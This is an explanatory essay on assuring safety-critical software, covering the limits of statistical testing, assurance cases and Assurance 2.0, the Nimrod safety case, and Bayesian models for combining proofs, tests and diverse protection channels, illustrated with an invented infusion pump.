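Suppose one program fails once in a billion hours on average and another fails once in a million. In a 10,000-hour test, the better program has a 99.999% chance of running without a failure, and the worse one has a 99% chance. If engineers initially think a program is equally likely to have either failure rate, a test without failures raises their confidence that it has the lower one from 50% to only about 50.2%. The test therefore gives a team that has met a target of one failure per billion hours almost no evidence to show anyone else.

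Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on such extremely reliable software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand lower than 1 in 10,000. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety equipment, much as the pump has a valve in case its limiter fails. This approach is harder to use in an aircraft that can't fly without its software.

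Civil aviation guidelines instead acknowledged that no available method could give enough confidence that software would fail so rarely, and asked for good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that these were not strong enough evidence to replace the demonstration that nobody could give. In 2011 they complained that their own argument was being cited to defend the practice. They wanted regulators to admit how much confidence the evidence supports, and then decide openly whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could, for instance, set a less demanding target for a system's first years in service.

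Littlewood and Strigini never set a universal limit on how low a probability of failure on demand anyone can support, though people often cite their 1993 paper as setting one at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Their review also corrects this misreading, and they call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. A nuclear protection program may have only a few lines of code and no operating system, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. Designers of a proposed British reactor wanted its protection system to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the target for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

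## What an assurance case is and what it adds

An assurance case joins proofs, tests and other evidence into one structured argument about a system. Engineers need one because no single method covers everything the hospital wants to know about its pump. Somebody has to combine the evidence and look for what is missing, and an assurance case lets other people check that work.

An assurance case has a claim about the system at the top. An argument step gives the reason this claim follows from more specific claims, called subclaims. Further steps break the subclaims down until each rests on evidence, such as a test report. A sideclaim is a condition that must hold for a step to be sound. If engineers argue that a pump is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the sideclaim is that the list is complete.

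Engineers often draw assurance cases as diagrams in one of two notations, though an indented list also works. The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds the two similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step and GSN on the overall structure.

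### A case for the pump

Suppose the hospital wants to use the pump in intensive care and counts each patient's treatment as one demand. Its target is an overdose in fewer than 1 in 500 treatments. The pump and the evidence are invented, and the target is much higher than a real hospital would want so that the tests stay short.

- Claim: In intensive care, fewer than 1 treatment in 500 gives the patient a drug faster than the doctor prescribed.
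  - Argument step: The patient can receive too much only if the pump runs above *M*, or if *M* is too high for the prescription and the drug in the bag. If each happens in fewer than 1 treatment in 1,000, one or the other happens in fewer than 1 in 500.
  - Sideclaim: There is no other way for the patient to receive too much.
    - Evidence: A hazard analysis, in which nurses, pharmacists and engineers went through a treatment step by step and asked what could go wrong.
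  - Subclaim: The pump runs above *M* in fewer than 1 treatment in 1,000.
    - Argument step: The pump can run above *M* only if the limiter's output is above *M* or the motor runs faster than the limiter's output.
    - Subclaim: The limiter's output is never above *M*.
      - Evidence: A machine-checked proof about the limiter's source code.
      - Sideclaim: *M* never changes while the limiter is running. Evidence: A model checker tried every order of events.
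      - Sideclaim: The compiled program does what the source code does. Evidence: The developers used a verified compiler.
      - Assumption: The processor works as its manufacturer describes.
    - Subclaim: The motor runs faster than the limiter's output in fewer than 1 treatment in 1,000.
      - Evidence: 4,603 simulated treatments on a real pump without a failure.
      - Sideclaim: The simulated treatments are a random sample of what happens in intensive care. Evidence: The engineers drew them at random from the unit's records.
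  - Subclaim: *M* is too high in fewer than 1 treatment in 1,000.
    - Evidence: Pharmacists checked *M* in 5,000 treatments chosen at random and never found it too high.

The main items of evidence each leave a gap that another one fills.

| Evidence | What it supports | The gap it leaves | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The limiter's output is at most *M*, whatever the inputs | The motor may run too fast | Tests on a real pump |
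| Tests | The motor rarely runs too fast | The test rig always had the right *M*, but staff may enter a wrong one | The pharmacists' check |
| Hazard analysis | There are only two ways for the patient to receive too much | It doesn't show how often either happens | The proof, the tests and the pharmacists' check |

The case produces no new facts about how the pump behaves. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) says that a case organises the reasons for believing that a system is safe but "cannot create these reasons", which have to come from the design. The case shows the hospital what its facts support and what they don't. If the hospital had started with only the proof and the tests, the subclaim about *M* would have had no supporting evidence, and someone would have seen the need for the pharmacists' check.

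The assumption about the processor also has no argument or evidence supporting it. Jackson wants engineers to list such assumptions so that everyone knows who has to deal with them. When a product has no particular customer, the assumptions become disclaimers, and his example is a warning that an infusion pump may fail underwater.

### Cases and prescribed activities

Safety cases come mainly from British regulation. The nuclear industry began using them after the 1957 Windscale accident. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry.

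Early safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering a reactor whose shutdown system used computers had no good way to fit the software into such a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. By 2015, according to Rushby, the US Food and Drug Administration required a safety case from companies seeking clearance for infusion pumps.

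Developers of civil aircraft software show the regulator that they have met the objectives in DO-178C, but DO-178C does not explain why meeting them is enough. In an assurance case, developers choose their own evidence but have to explain why it is enough.

Rushby tried to reconstruct the missing argument for the part of DO-178C on reviewing a program's high-level requirements. Two of the seven objectives fit together easily. Together they require the software's requirements to include, correctly, everything the aircraft's system requires and nothing else. The purpose of the other five is less clear. One is that the requirements must be verifiable, and Rushby suggests that this just makes it more likely that engineers can do the two main checks properly.

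Not knowing the argument makes it hard to try a new method. The previous version, DO-178B, allowed alternatives if developers could explain how these would meet the safety objectives, but it didn't explain how its own methods met them. DO-178C now mentions an assurance case as one way for developers to present their explanation. An engineer who wanted to replace one of the pump's tests with a proof could look up which subclaim the test supports and check whether the proof supports it as well.

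On the other hand, many more people scrutinise a guideline than an assurance case. A committee spent over five years revising DO-178B, and the aviation industry has decades of experience with the result. A case written for one system may have no readers except its developers and a regulator. This lack of scrutiny was Rushby's largest concern about assurance cases. He proposed a sensible compromise in which an industry agrees on templates and developers adapt them to their own systems.

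### Assurance 2.0

Many assurance cases contain steps in which the subclaims make a claim likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in which every step in a finished case should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims and sideclaims are true, the claim must be true.

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, points out that showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. But if the three stages of a program take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the program finishes within 10 milliseconds, provided that passing data between the stages takes no more than 1 millisecond, a condition called the sideclaim. Other specialists object that real systems are too complex and uncertain for deduction. Rushby replies that his method confines the uncertainty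 to the evidence, where assessors can find it.

Engineers often don't know at the start of a project what would make a step in the argument deductive. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest adding a sideclaim that amounts to "something missing here", with no supporting evidence, as a reminder to return to the step.

The method allows only five kinds of step.

| Kind of step | What engineers do | Example from the pump |
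|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Make a general claim precise | "Overdoses are rare" becomes "fewer than 1 treatment in 500" |
| Decomposition | Divide a claim among parts or hazards | The pump runs above *M*, or *M* is too high |
| Calculation | Work out one figure from others | 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 500 |
| Substitution | Support a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The source code is right, so the compiled program is right |
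| Evidence incorporation | Turn a result into a claim about what someone measured | The checker accepted the proof |

Evidence usually enters a case in two steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe as going from "something measured" to "something useful". The engineers measured no failures in 4,603 simulated treatments. The useful claim is that the motor runs too fast in fewer than 1 in 1,000 treatments in intensive care. Inferring that claim from the measurement requires the statistics of the zero-failure test, and the test's conditions become sideclaims. The shortened list for the pump shows only the sideclaim about the random sample, but a full case would include the others.

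Evidence also has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose engineers argue that their test oracle is sound because it worked well on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, an oracle that still used the old requirements would have done equally well on that version. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight until someone finds out more about the changes.

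A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an assurance case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of argument. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a log showing that a pump on a ward ran above *M*. Others only remove the support for a claim, such as the discovery that the tests were run on an older version of the software. The engineers then have to either answer the defeater, for example with records of repeating the tests on the current version, or change the pump or the case.

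The people who write an assurance case won't be able to answer every defeater, or reason to doubt the case. Engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that a third is very unlikely on any mission, but a third could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a residual doubt. Someone should estimate how likely the third fault is and how much harm it would do, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision.

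### A hazard that nobody thought of

Engineers could look for defeaters forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule is to stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no new information would change the decision to use the system. Rushby takes the idea from philosophers' work on knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice correctly believes it is two o'clock because a clock reads two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief isn't knowledge, because learning that the clock had stopped would take away her reason for believing it. An engineer would say that she should have considered whether the clock was working.

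Now suppose some treatments in intensive care need more than one bag of the drug. To avoid a gap, nurses start a second pump shortly before the first bag runs out, so both pumps run for a few minutes. Neither pump exceeds *M*, but the patient can receive up to twice the prescribed maximum. If this happens in 1 treatment in 20, overdoses are at least 25 times as common as the hospital's target allows. The proof, the tests and the pharmacists' records are all still correct. The only false statement below the top claim is the sideclaim that the patient cannot receive too much in any other way.

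Whether the case was indefeasible depends on the definition. The strict definition requires that no information exists that would change the decision. The case never met that standard, though nobody knew it. Rushby says it is more realistic to require only that we cannot imagine any such information. The case met this standard if the team had tried hard to think of other hazards and failed. A case can therefore pass the only version of the test that people can apply and still have a false top-level claim.

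Rushby anticipates the question of how anyone can know they have thought of everything. He answers that engineers can turn this doubt into questions about evidence by asking what method the team used to look for hazards, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked before. For the pump, an assessor might learn that the team had studied one pump at a time and had never watched a nurse change a bag, and might then discover the second pump.

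These are good questions, but they don't fully answer the objection. A method's history can show that it rarely misses a hazard, but not that it has found them all this time. Indefeasibility is therefore more useful as a strict rule for when to stop looking than as a description of what the engineers have achieved. The structure of the case still helps after the discovery, because it lets the hospital see that it has to redo only the hazard analysis and the top step.

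### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the aircraft by 2005, and it was the best chance anyone had to find the danger. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how they missed it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* sets out what went wrong, including these mistakes:

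| What the safety case's authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, couplings on operational aircraft leaked about once a fortnight |

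The Nimrod safety case also left 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave (2017), a judge who had led the inquiry, adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the fatal hazard was among them. He recalls that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed.

All the organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for 30 years. This was a proven-in-use argument, but its conditions did not hold because the aircraft were getting older and the air force was using them much more heavily than before.

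A better argument would not have been enough to prevent this, because the mistakes in the table are false statements of fact, and even a fully deductive argument can start from false statements. A mechanic who knew the aircraft could have corrected most of these mistakes. Looking for defeaters might have worked, but only if the people looking had asked such a mechanic.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long, that outside consultants often wrote them without having seen the equipment, and that auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He calls the result "paper safety". An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. Haddon-Cave also warns about diagrams. He had seen GSN charts that were yards long, and he says complexity gives people false comfort.

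Nevertheless, he wanted to keep safety cases and still considered them invaluable in 2017. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, giving a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The British government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014).

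### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, raised this objection to safety cases in 2011. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report that she thought a safety case might do harm even if it cost nothing. They reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that developers always leave them until the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

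Wilkinson, a former regulator who worked on Britain's offshore safety case regime, agrees that the risk is real. But he says British and Australian regulators challenge every case rigorously, and he thinks Leveson paid too little attention to their role. The Nimrod safety case failed despite independent scrutiny, so his defence depends on how good the challenge is.

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to challenge their own claims from the beginning. Besides recording defeaters, developers can write a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the pump, someone would try to show that at least 1 treatment in 500 leads to an overdose. That person would have a good reason to look for overdoses by observing an intensive care unit overnight, and might well see two pumps running at once. But a countercase can become a formality as easily as a safety case can,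 especially if its author works for the company that wants to sell the pump.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence for or against the value of assurance cases. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", and they have no obvious reason to understate it, since they work at York, where GSN was developed. They discuss a 2017 review by Rinehart and colleagues, which collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. The review relied on interviews and published literature, and very little of that literature was systematic empirical work. Habli and colleagues also dismiss reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

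In 2020 Graydon built on the review by turning its broad claims into testable hypotheses. Testing them would be hard, because almost no company would pay to assure the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

A 2003 review by the Vectra Group looked at what people thought of Britain's safety case regime. Wilkinson quotes its conclusion that there was good support for the view that the regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions were mixed about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review is useful evidence about how safety cases might help, but because it reports perceptions, it doesn't show that they reduce accidents.

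A fair test would compare safety cases with the alternatives, and the result may differ between industries. Leveson pointed to America's nuclear submarines as a comparison. Wilkinson replied that one organisation runs that fleet, with only a few classes of boat, so detailed rules can cover them all. Offshore platforms vary much more, and many companies run them. If he is right, safety cases are most useful where systems are too varied or too new to write good rules in advance.

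Accident figures don't settle whether safety cases make an industry safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. But other things changed in those years, and Wilkinson himself warns that records of ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a major disaster like Piper Alpha.

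## Proof and testing as support for one claim

In the pump's assurance case, the proof supports a claim about the limiter and the tests support a claim about the motor. Engineers often have a proof and a series of failure-free tests that support the same claim, for instance that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Together these ought to give more confidence than either alone. The size of the increase depends on whether the same mistake could undermine both.

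### Why more tests are not enough

If an engineer is 99% sure of a test's assumptions, 4,603 demands without a failure leave about 2% doubt that the pump meets its target, half from the statistics and half from the assumptions. Ten times as many tests would remove nearly all the statistical doubt but none of the doubt about the assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) treats this as a reason to add another argument that rests on different assumptions. A proof, for example, doesn't assume that the test demands match real use.

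If two independent arguments each leave 10% doubt about a claim, together they leave 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think arguments are unlikely to be independent, just as separately written programs are unlikely to fail independently. People were already combining arguments, as in the assurance case for Sizewell B's software, without any theory of how much confidence this added.

### Littlewood and Wright's model

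Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network to measure the gain in confidence. The network consists of six uncertain quantities, each with a table of probabilities showing how it depends on the others.

| Variable | What it represents | What it depends on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the model |
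| S | The system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd), which nobody knows | Z |
| O | Whether the test oracle is correct | Z |
| V | Whether the proof succeeds | Z and S |
| T | Whether the tests show a failure | O and S |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the system | V and T |

If the test oracle is correct, a system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of S passes *n* tests with probability (1 − S)ⁿ. The model's pessimistic assumption is that every system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong, and passes the proof if the specification is wrong. If the specification is correct, a perfect system nearly always passes the proof and an imperfect one rarely does. After a successful proof and tests without failures, the assessor can use Bayes' rule to calculate the remaining doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

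In the most encouraging example, 4,602 tests without a failure leave 12% doubt on their own, and the proof alone also leaves 12%. Together they leave 4.5%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

The example starts from these beliefs about the specification and the oracle:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | 25% | 40% |
| Specification wrong | 25% | 10% |

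These beliefs are odd because they make the oracle more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when it is right (38%). Littlewood and Wright expect doubt about the specification to go with doubt about the oracle, and they describe the association in this example as positive. The probabilities they print reproduce their results but make the association negative.

Reversing the association, while keeping the specification and the oracle each as likely to be correct as before, makes the proof much less useful. The same formulas then give 12% doubt after the proof, 13% after the tests and 9% after both. Another of Littlewood and Wright's examples has a positive association, and there a proof reduces the doubt left by testing only from 7.4% to 6.2%. So a one-third reduction in doubt is close to the best an assessor could hope for in cases like these, and a reduction of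 a sixth to a third is more typical when the oracle comes from the specification.

### One wrong specification, two wrong results

In the earlier pump example, a nurse set *M* twice as high as the prescription allowed, and the proof still succeeded because the specification mentions only *M*. An engineer who builds a test oracle from that specification will compare the flow with *M*, so the pump will also pass every test. Both methods give the same wrong answer because they rely on the same specification.

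In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, the 10% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. More tests or a better proof checker would hardly reduce that doubt, but an oracle built from the doctor's prescription would, because the oracle could be right when the specification is wrong.

Another remedy is to check the specification before testing begins. Bloomfield and Rushby explored this in December 2025 with a similar network. They added a variable for testability, meaning how likely tests derived from a specification are to reveal whether it is correct. They assumed that 95% of correct specifications are highly testable, but only 20% of incorrect ones. If engineers test only systems with highly testable specifications, an incorrect system's chance of passing falls from 33.07% to 13.33%, while a correct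 system's chance rises slightly, from 98.53% to 99.45%.

Screening works here mainly by removing wrong specifications, which also removes bad oracles. Among incorrect systems, the share with a bad oracle falls from 35% to 10%.

The two headline figures, 33.07% and 13.33%, don't follow from the table that Bloomfield and Rushby print. The table gives an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is bad, and with that number the acceptance rate falls from 13.7% to 7.6%. The chance would have to be about 86% to produce the headline figures. Screening helps a good deal either way, but the size of the benefit depends on inputs that Bloomfield and Rushby say they "plucked from the air". This model is useful only for exploring how beliefs fit together, which is the use they recommend for such models.

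### When good news lowers confidence

Supportive evidence can also make an assessor less confident. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert starts 99.6% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. After 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

This happens because the expert expected some failures even from an acceptable system. If the specification is correct, the expert thinks the pfd is probably about 1 in 2,500, which should have produced about seven failures. Seeing none raises the expert's probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and that a wrong specification usually comes with a bad system.

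Adding a proof to a test can have the same effect. Another example gives these levels of confidence in the same claim:

| | No proof | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| 10,006 clean tests | 99.96% | 96.7% |

The proof raises confidence when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests multiplies doubt by almost 90. This expert believes that nearly all programs contain some fault, so a program has less than a 1% chance of passing the proof if the specification is correct. If the specification is wrong, the program is certain to pass. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%.

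Littlewood and Wright found these cases by a computer search and doubt that real experts hold such beliefs. Much of the effect comes from assuming that any program can pass a proof against a wrong specification. Real specifications are rarely so permissive. The pump's specification does not account for milligrams, but a limiter that outputs twice *M* would still fail it. If a wrong specification were as hard to satisfy as a correct one, passing the proof would be no reason to suspect the specification.

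If a large program passes its proof far more easily than anyone expected, someone should still reread the specification before relying on the proof.

In this model, passing every test can only raise the probability that a system is perfect or leave it unchanged, because a perfect system is certain to pass.

### What a chance of perfection is worth

A proof can contribute something that no feasible amount of testing can, which is a reason to believe that the system will never fail. Let *P* be the probability that a system is perfect, and suppose that if it is imperfect, its pfd is *q*. Its chance of surviving *n* independent demands is

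*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

However large *n* becomes, this never falls below *P*. By contrast, any system with a pfd above zero will almost certainly fail eventually.

Now suppose the system has survived *n* demands. Writing *x* for (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the chance that it survives another *n* is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

For a pump with a 0.9 probability of perfection and 4,603 clean tests, the answer depends surprisingly little on *q*.

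| Pfd if the pump is imperfect | Chance that an imperfect pump passes the tests | Chance that a pump that has passed survives 4,603 more demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 6,400 | 49% | 97.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.5% | 99.6% |

A very bad pump would have failed the tests already, and a very good one will probably survive the next 4,603 demands too. The worst pump is one that had about an even chance of passing. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives the lowest possible value for any *q*:

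2√*P* / (1 + √*P*)

The guaranteed minimum is about 97.4% when *P* is 0.9 and about 83% when *P* is 0.5. It is zero when *P* is zero, because the chance of surviving is then *x*, which can be as small as we like. Clean tests therefore give no guaranteed minimum above zero unless the assessor already believes something about the system.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst case is always a single value of *q*. The assessor therefore needs no detailed opinion about how bad an imperfect system might be, which experts have little practice in judging. With a uniform prior, the assessor would infer from the same clean run a 99.999% chance of surviving the next 4,603 demands. This prior seems more cautious because it gives an imperfect pump an average pfd of one half, but a pump that bad would almost certainly have failed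 the tests.

The guarantee weakens for longer predictions. The minimum is about 93% for ten times as many demands as the pump has survived, and 90% for unlimited use. One failure removes the guarantee, because it proves that the system is imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, since engineers take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails.

Believing that the system might be perfect also helps when an assessor isn't sure that the tests were independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that, under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with such doubt, confidence in a pfd bound first rises during a long run of tests without failures, then falls towards zero as the run begins to suggest that the tests were repeating one another. If the system might be perfect, perfection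 is another good explanation for the run, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that further failure-free tests then can't reduce confidence.

### Where could 0.9 come from?

A developer's record is one possible source for the probability that its next program is perfect. Eight perfect programs in a row would give 9/10, by the same rule that gave 11/12 after ten successful projects. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems in a related way. But nobody can know that the earlier programs were perfect, only that they have not failed so far.

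The slightly weaker claim that a system is quasi-perfect avoids part of this problem. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) calls a system quasi-perfect if its pfd is so small that it will probably never fail in its lifetime. For example, a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if its pfd is 1 in 10,000. Engineers can hope to find evidence for that figure in operating records, although no record can establish a pfd of exactly zero.

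Zhao and colleagues report that, in the worst case, even an endless run of failure-free tests on the new system doesn't raise confidence that it is perfect, because a tiny probability of failure on demand (pfd) would explain the run just as well. The 0.9 confidence in perfection therefore has to come largely from how engineers built and analysed the system.

A machine-checked proof is the most obvious evidence for the claim, but it is not enough by itself. Fonseca and colleagues found faults in all three verified systems they studied, although those were research prototypes. The verified part of seL4 has a far better record. An assessor would have to judge whether the new system is more like those prototypes or seL4, and how likely its specification and trusted base are to be correct.

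Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed asking people who certify aircraft to estimate the probability that software is fault-free. They would ask a question such as "Of 100 programs that met a certain group of objectives, how many might ever fail because of the faults those objectives address?" They would also count programs with long, clean service records. They admit that both methods have weaknesses.

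They believe this reasoning explains why aircraft certification works. Flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type might make a billion. The tests can't support a prediction over a billion flights, but a regulator needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six. If *P* is 0.9 and each period has no more flights than all those before it combined, the chance of getting through the next period without a failure is at least about 97.4%.

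This fits the way fleets grow, and it does not require measuring a failure rate of one in a billion hours. But the theory depends on a value of *P* that nobody has measured, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that few organisations have the data to support one. For now, the formulas calculate results from an expert's judgement that *P* is 0.9.

### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Either of two systems can shut down the reactor at Sizewell B. The primary system runs on software and does many other jobs, such as testing its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that something so complex was perfect. The secondary system does much less and doesn't need software to work. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it was simple enough for someone to claim that its design had no faults, though no regulator would have treated this as certain.

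Their analysis grew out of Littlewood's work on assessing the plant in the early 1990s. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A fails on a random demand with probability *p*A, and B is imperfect with probability *p*B. If both numbers are known, the argument, which leaves aside hardware breakdowns, runs as follows:

1. The reactor stays unprotected on a demand only if A and B both fail.
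2. B can fail only if it is imperfect.
3. So the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B was either perfect or imperfect from the day its builders finished it, and this has no influence on which demand arrives today or on whether A fails on it.
5. Therefore the probability of system failure is at most *p*A × *p*B.

Zhao and colleagues picture this as drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds a ball for each demand the reactor might make, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for each design that B's developers might have produced, and the ball is black if that design is imperfect. The draw from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

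Suppose A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound on the pfd is then 1 in 100,000. If 100 teams each designed a B for a different plant, we would expect about 99 plants to have protection that never fails in this way, and one to have protection that might fail as often as A does. The actual pfd at any one plant is therefore either zero or some value up to 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 100,000 bound averages over these two cases because we don't know which applies.

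As the example of the two limiters showed, multiplying two channels' failure rates doesn't give the probability that both fail, because a demand that makes one channel fail is often hard for the other as well. Hard demands don't invalidate the new result, because a perfect B handles all of them and the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The proof is evidence that makes *p*B small, but "B has a valid proof" can't replace "B is perfect" in this argument. That change would make step 2 false, because a system with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong.

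### When the two probabilities are uncertain

Real assessors don't know *p*A and *p*B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the plant's engineers are equally likely to have understood the reactor well or badly.

| | *p*A | *p*B | *p*A × *p*B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They understood it well | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| They understood it badly | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
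| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, which is too low. The right figure is the average of the products, and it is 64% higher.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with such links by setting aside a probability *C* that something common to both channels is wrong, such as the requirements. They assume that the system then fails on every demand. The bound becomes

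*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*A × *P*B

where *P*A and *P*B are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities if nothing common is wrong. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*A and 1 in 100 for *P*B, which gives about 2 in 100,000. They call these values plausible and conservative, but also say that nobody has experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection.

The target for the whole protection system at Sizewell B was 200 times stricter than that, at 1 failure in 10 million demands. Improving either channel would not close the gap, because *C* alone is 100 times the target. An assessor would need strong evidence that the two channels do not share a mistaken requirement. A proof and a test oracle can share a mistaken requirement in the same way.

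Littlewood and Povyakalo found another method, which needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. The assessor multiplies the two claimed upper bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*B is too, can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 1 in 100 million. But 85% is not much confidence for a reactor, and the method puts no limit on the pfd in the other 15% of cases.

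### False alarms and simple monitors

A second channel reduces missed shutdowns but can cause unnecessary ones. Both channels have to fail for the system to miss a demand, whereas either can shut down a healthy reactor. Adding B therefore adds B's false alarms to A's. They occur at a rate of at most

(probability that B is imperfect in this respect) × (its false-alarm rate if it is)

Whether B is worth having depends on how serious each kind of failure is. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive, and in some other systems a false alarm can be dangerous.

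The same reasoning applies to a simple monitor that watches a complex system and raises an alarm when it misbehaves. The rate of undetected failures is at most

*M* + *F* × *P*

where *F* is the complex system's failure rate, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as sensors. If flight software fails once in 10 million hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the product is one undetected failure in 10 billion hours. That is ten times better than the usual target for airliners, and no test needs to last a billion hours. However, engineers still have to show that *M* is below one in a billion, and they can't do that by testing either. The aircraft also needs another system to take over when the alarm sounds.

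Estimating how well a monitor works requires detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned movements. If the log counts failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to use the data cautiously. False alarms are also hard to identify, because when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

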